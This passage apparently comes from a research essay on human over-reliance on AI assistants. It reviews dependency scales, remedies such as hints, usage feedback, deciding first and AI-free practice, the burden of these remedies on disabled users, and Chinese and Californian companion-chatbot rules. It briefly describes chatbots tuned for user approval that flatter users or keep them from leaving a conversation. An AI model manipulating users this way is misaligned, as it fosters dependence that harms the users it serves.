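- used it more than they intended.

Several items are rough versions of the tests above. The last resembles comparing predicted with actual use, and the one before it resembles the demand for limits. But the score averages all the items. On a five-point scale, one student could score 3 by strongly agreeing with the first four items, strongly disagreeing with the last four and staying neutral on the critical thinking item, and another could score 3 with the opposite answers. The first student relies on AI heavily and calmly, like the accountant's client, while the second can do the work alone but has trouble controlling her use.

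Alqahtani analysed answers from 227 students in Riyadh and found that those with higher AI dependency scores had more confidence in their academic ability. Zhang found the opposite among Chinese students. Alqahtani does not treat dependency as necessarily harmful, and says that the short dependency scale can't fully separate adaptive from maladaptive use. Some of the Riyadh students may also have been rating how well they do with AI's help.

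Other scales ask about feelings that heavy users may not have. The 74 young adults who told Milton and colleagues that they were dependent on chatbots mostly rejected the idea that they couldn't bear to lose access to them, and their typical answer, "strongly disagree", was the same as everyone else's. Session length did not separate the groups either. A scale built around distress would miss most of these people, but their frequent use doesn't show that they are being harmed.

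In 2025, Ciudad-Fernández, Von Hammerstein and Billieux criticised the idea of "ChatGPT addiction", arguing that researchers had borrowed criteria from addiction without showing that users suffered real harm or lost control. Milton and colleagues cite them on the risk of treating ordinary behaviour as a disorder. For example, being "preoccupied" is a sign of trouble when the object is a drug, but the word could also describe a programmer who thinks about a chatbot all day because of a deadline.

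The criticism applies to many questionnaires, but it doesn't show that nobody loses control. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit entries in which people described their own addictive use. Some were absorbed in role-play, some in a chatbot companion, and some in endless questions and answers. Shen and colleagues looked for people with this problem, so their study can't show how common it is. Most of the use they describe is also very different from having AI draft reports at work.

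A questionnaire would be more useful if it reported control, distress and practical need as separate scores. An employer or a clinic could then use it to decide who should take the slower tests. A high score on control would be a reason to offer limits and compare predictions with logs, and a high score on need would be a reason to test unaided work. Before anyone relies on the scores, researchers should check them against those tests in the same people.

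## What weakens the loop, and at what cost?

Suppose the housing charity wants to help both Tom and Amina. A time limit won't restore Amina's writing skills, and Tom has already overridden limits. Amina mainly needs practice. Tom could use practice too, but he also dreads a blank page, so he may do better with an assistant that asks for his main point before it offers a draft.

Each remedy suits some mechanisms and not others, and the evidence for most of them is thin.

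| What drives the loop | Possible remedy | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing skill | Hints in place of answers | A large school trial | Students may switch to another chatbot |
| Fading skill | Regular work without AI | Mathematical models | Slower or worse work |
| Not noticing how much one delegates | Feedback on one's own use | One trial with a borderline result | Apparently small |
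| Overestimating the time saved | Showing people their own times | No direct test | May increase use where AI is faster |
| Accepting answers without thinking | Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Experiments on short decisions | People dislike it |
| Habit and weak self-control | Limits and reminders | Good for limits on phone apps | The work still has to be done |
| Products tuned for approval | Training that rewards later unaided success | Simulated students | Hard to measure in real users |

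A remedy can weaken a loop by weakening only one of its links. If hints halve the skill that a student loses by using AI, they also halve the feedback through skill, even if she still turns to AI whenever she feels stuck. If the loop has a tipping point, a small remedy before that point can achieve more than a large one after it.

### Hints and guidance

The best-known test of hints is the Turkish mathematics trial by Bastani and colleagues. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), it involved roughly 1,000 students, and ordinary GPT-4 improved practice scores by 48%. But ordinary GPT-4 also lowered exam scores. A version that gave hints prevented this fall, though its users did no better on the exam than students without AI. The researchers had also supplied the hint version with correct solutions, whereas ordinary GPT-4 often got the problems wrong, so part of the hint version's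 advantage may have come from accuracy rather than the hints.

Students can use hints to avoid thinking, too. *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025) reports that learners favoured hints that made the answer easier to find over hints that encouraged reflection. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) cite older tutoring software whose users tended to learn less if they kept asking for hints until it revealed the answer. They also cite evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker students and make them rely on the system more, and that students get around restrictions when they also have an unrestricted chatbot. Most students have one. In the Chilean econometrics course, nearly all already studied with general AI tools, so some would have switched to ChatGPT if the course assistant had refused to answer.

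Gallegos left the answers available and sent students advice instead. The earlier emails, which only encouraged students to use the assistant, had no detectable effect on midterm grades. The later emails, which advised using it as a tutor, raised final-exam grades by about 0.2 standard deviations and the pass rate by about 13 percentage points, from 65%. Among business students, the gain came from the exam's open questions and not its multiple-choice questions, which fits the advice about reasoning step by step.

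The result is encouraging because three emails cost almost nothing, although the effect on grades could be anywhere from nearly zero to about 0.4. The emails seem to have made reliance more productive, but they also increased use of the assistant. Students who learn more need less help later, but they also have more reason to open the assistant if they find it more useful. The course ended before anyone could see which effect was larger.

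### Showing people how they use AI

Maier and colleagues tested whether people would ask an AI for fewer answers if they saw how much of the work they were leaving to it. In August 2026 they had 704 adults in the UK practise ten fraction problems and then take a six-problem test without AI. Most participants practised with an assistant that explained the method by default and gave the full answer only on request.

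After each problem, some participants saw short feedback on how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. A chart placed the work between "All with you" and "Mostly the assistant". Other participants earned points for each correct answer: ten if they had worked alone or asked only for guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the full answer.

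| Group | Practice problems with a request for the full answer | Score on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI | 18% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI and points | 15% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

With the groups combined, people who got feedback asked for the answer on about five percentage points fewer problems and scored about five points higher on the test. Both differences were statistically significant in the preregistered one-sided tests (p = 0.026 and p = 0.030), but would narrowly miss the usual threshold in two-sided tests. The feedback only brought people back to about the level of those who had practised without AI.

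The most relevant result for a reliance loop is that people who had asked for the full answer to one problem asked again on the next 69.7% of the time without feedback and 55.9% with it. So feedback may weaken the tendency for one request to lead to another, at least within a session. These percentages don't measure how strong that tendency is, because people differed enormously in how often they asked for answers, and someone who always asks will always repeat. The feedback also appeared after every problem, so the trial can't show what happens once it stops.

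It is unclear why the feedback worked. It did not make people noticeably better at predicting their own test scores, though we might expect that improvement if it had corrected a false belief about what they had learned. It may have just reminded them to try, or made them feel watched.

The points did not significantly reduce requests for answers or improve test scores, but they made people consult the assistant less overall, even though asking for guidance did not affect their points. A manager who rewards staff for avoiding AI could likewise lead them to give up useful explanations along with the answers. Real money might have worked better than points, but it could also have made people warier of asking for any help.

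Access to AI did little measurable harm in this trial, unlike in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, where most AI users mainly sought answers and later skipped more problems than those who sought hints. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to request the full answer discouraged people from doing so, since fewer than 40% of those with ordinary AI access ever did. Advance notice may matter as much, because people who know they will have to work alone have a reason to practise. Maier and colleagues told participants beforehand that they would take the test alone, whereas Liu and colleagues removed the AI without warning. If advance notice explains the difference in results, schools and employers could achieve a good deal just by announcing an unaided test.

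Correcting the speedup illusion would require a different kind of feedback, showing people their own times with and without AI, which Yu and colleagues did not try. Showing them once might not be enough, since Biswas and colleagues found that people can be slow to change their beliefs about an AI. Accurate times would also encourage people to use AI wherever it really is faster, but that is a cost only if the aim is to reduce use, which it shouldn't be.

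### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

An assistant can also ask people to commit to an answer before it shows its own. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs like this with 199 people, who chose ingredient swaps to make meals healthier. A simulated AI suggested swaps but was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide first and could then revise their choice, while others had to wait for the AI's suggestion or click to see it. People were less likely to accept wrong suggestions with these designs than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

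Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. A company that trains or selects its products on user approval would therefore tend to remove these designs. They also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't, though people who don't may need the help more. Maier and colleagues looked for a similar inequality in the effects of their feedback and found no sign of one.

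The experiment measured whether people accepted bad advice, not whether they wanted less advice afterwards. Deciding first is also quick only when the answer is short. A doctor can note a diagnosis in a few seconds before looking at the AI's, but if Tom has to draft a whole funding application first, he has already done most of the work. Asking him to write three lines on what he wants to argue would be a sensible compromise, although it would exercise less of his skill.

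### One day in five without AI

The most specific proposal for preserving skill comes from Park and colleagues, who argue that people should do 20% of their tasks without AI. Their simulation doesn't support their claim that modest rules of this sort "preserve the majority of human capability". With an AI at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, the rule raises average human capability from about 0.16 to 0.31, a 92% increase but still less than a third of full capability.

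The figure also depends heavily on the model. With Huang and Vishnoi's model and the paper's default speed of forgetting, we can calculate the skill of someone who delegates as much as such a rule allows.

| Share of tasks done without AI | Capability, Park and colleagues | Skill, Huang and Vishnoi |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.16 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.18 |
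| 40% | 0.53 | 0.25 |

In both models, practice helps, and the first tenth helps least. To keep half of full capability, people need to do slightly under 40% of their tasks themselves in one model and two-thirds in the other. Neither model is a good basis for deciding how much to practice, because real skills probably fade at very different speeds, and a few difficult tasks may preserve more skill than many easy ones.

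Park and colleagues put the loss at about 20% of productivity on days without AI. That is hard to reconcile with their simulation, in which a person with a capability of 0.31 would replace an AI with a capability of 0.9. If the quality of work is proportional to capability, it would fall by about two-thirds on those days. Someone who still has the skill would lose much less, which is a good reason to start taking days without AI before the skill fades.

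People can also schedule practice for when mistakes matter least. Park and colleagues point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration already recommends that airline pilots fly manually more often during quiet phases of flight. This is a useful precedent, but it doesn't show that one task in five is the right amount. An employer could test different amounts by randomly assigning teams to write none, a tenth or a third of their reports without AI for six months, then comparing how well they work unaided and how much they choose to delegate.

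Huang and Vishnoi explore other remedies in their model. In the earlier example, a woman starts with a skill of 0.4, delegates 30% of her tasks, and ends up with no skill beside an AI at 0.5. Her errors are (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 and the AI's are 0.25, so she delegates more. If she counted an extra 0.11 against the AI whenever she delegated, its work would look no better to her than her own. At 30% she still practises enough to improve, so she would overtake the AI and become fully skilled. A teacher who penalised AI-written work, as the paper proposes, could have the same effect by catching 44% of it. But the model leaves out false accusations, which real detectors make.

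The paper also suggests that people should cut back faster when they see the AI do worse than they would. This doesn't help her, because the AI does better than she does throughout her decline. It can help only people who are better than the AI at some stage. All of these results are calculations, and nobody has yet tested the remedies on people.

### Limits, breaks and training

Allcott's experiment, in which optional time limits reduced phone use, is still the best evidence on how to counter habit and weak self-control. A long break from AI is less promising by itself, since two weeks without it made no clear difference to later use in the ChatGPT records that Zhao and colleagues collected. People who return from a break still face deadlines and the difficulty of starting a piece of writing.

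A company could also train a model by rewarding replies that leave the user better able to do the next task alone, rather than replies the user likes. David Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tried something similar in 2025, when they trained a small tutoring model on conversations with simulated students. They rewarded the model when the student could solve the problem after the conversation, and also for teaching without giving the answer away. They could adjust the balance between the two goals, but doing better on one tended to mean doing worse on the other.

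With real users, the company would have to wait for a user's next unaided task, which it would rarely see. It could ask users to take occasional tests, but people who volunteer for tests are probably not the ones most at risk. A model might also learn to prepare people only for the test. Most people who want a lease explained don't want to become better at reading leases, so a company should use this reward only where someone has asked to learn. Companies' commitments so far, such as tracking long-term usefulness, are much less specific.

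### People who cannot easily do without

Remedies that add effort burden some people far more than others. Suppose that a man with severe dyslexia uses a chatbot to write to his landlord. An assistant that asks him to try first might turn a five-minute letter into an hour's work, and practice will never make writing easy for him. A woman whose hands shake may be able to compose an email but not type it. Both rely on the chatbot more to compensate for a disability, as people rely on glasses, than out of habit.

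Other people rely on AI because they have nothing better. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may ask a chatbot about an eviction notice, and telling her to think it through first would still leave her without legal help. In the trial by Maier and colleagues, the least confident participants asked for the most answers and did worst on the test. They might gain the most from practice but would also struggle the most without the answers.

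An employer could exempt people with disabilities from a restriction, but those employees would then have to disclose their disabilities. Letting anyone turn off the restriction without giving a reason would be kinder, but Tom would turn it off too. The kind of feedback that Maier and colleagues tested avoids much of this problem, because it leaves every kind of help available and participants who received it did not report more mental effort than those with ordinary AI access.

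### What the law requires

China now has the most direct legal rules on dependence. Its Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services came into force on 15 July 2026, as Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports. They cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. According to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text, providers must not

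- flatter users so much that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships
- make dependence, addiction or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service
- keep a conversation going to stop a user from leaving.

When providers detect signs of excessive dependence, they must also show a prominent reminder that the user is talking to an AI. After every two hours of continuous use, they must remind users how long they have been using the service. They may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. Authorities can fine a service that refuses to comply up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000) if it has harmed someone's life or health. They can also suspend the service, which is a greater threat to a large company than the fine.

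The rule on leaving addresses a tactic that worked in the goodbye experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. The two-hour reminder seems less useful. The young adults who called themselves dependent in the survey by Milton and colleagues didn't have longer sessions than others, and a person could open a chatbot 30 times a day without seeing the reminder.

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), requires operators to tell users they are talking to an AI if they might reasonably think otherwise, and to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must suggest a break at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The text does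 not mention dependence. Digital Policy Alert lists 1 July 2027 as the start of annual reporting, which covers suicide prevention but not reliance.

On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which replaces the rules for minors with stricter ones. The law sets default limits for children of one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Operators must also turn off notifications and lasting memory by default, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and over. Only a parent can change these settings. California laws normally take effect on the 1 January after signing, and some later, so the three-hour reminder was probably still the rule in December 2026.

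The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill. Under the new law, an operator must check users' ages or give everyone the protections for children, so an isolated adult who talks to a companion app every evening might have to prove his age or accept the limits.

Neither country's rules cover ordinary work assistants. The Chinese measures exclude work assistants, customer service, question-answering and study tools unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the measures as targeted rules, separate from China's broader regulation of generative AI. SB 243 excludes bots used only for purposes such as productivity, internal research or technical assistance, and SB 1119 exempts certain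 workplace and educational chatbots.

A general chatbot is harder to classify because the same product can write a user's reports and console her. The consoling could bring it under either country's rules, but the duties they impose would do little about her reliance on it for reports. If a chatbot never flattered Amina, let her leave at once and gave her every reminder the Chinese measures require, it would comply with their main rules on dependence, but she could still lose the ability to write.
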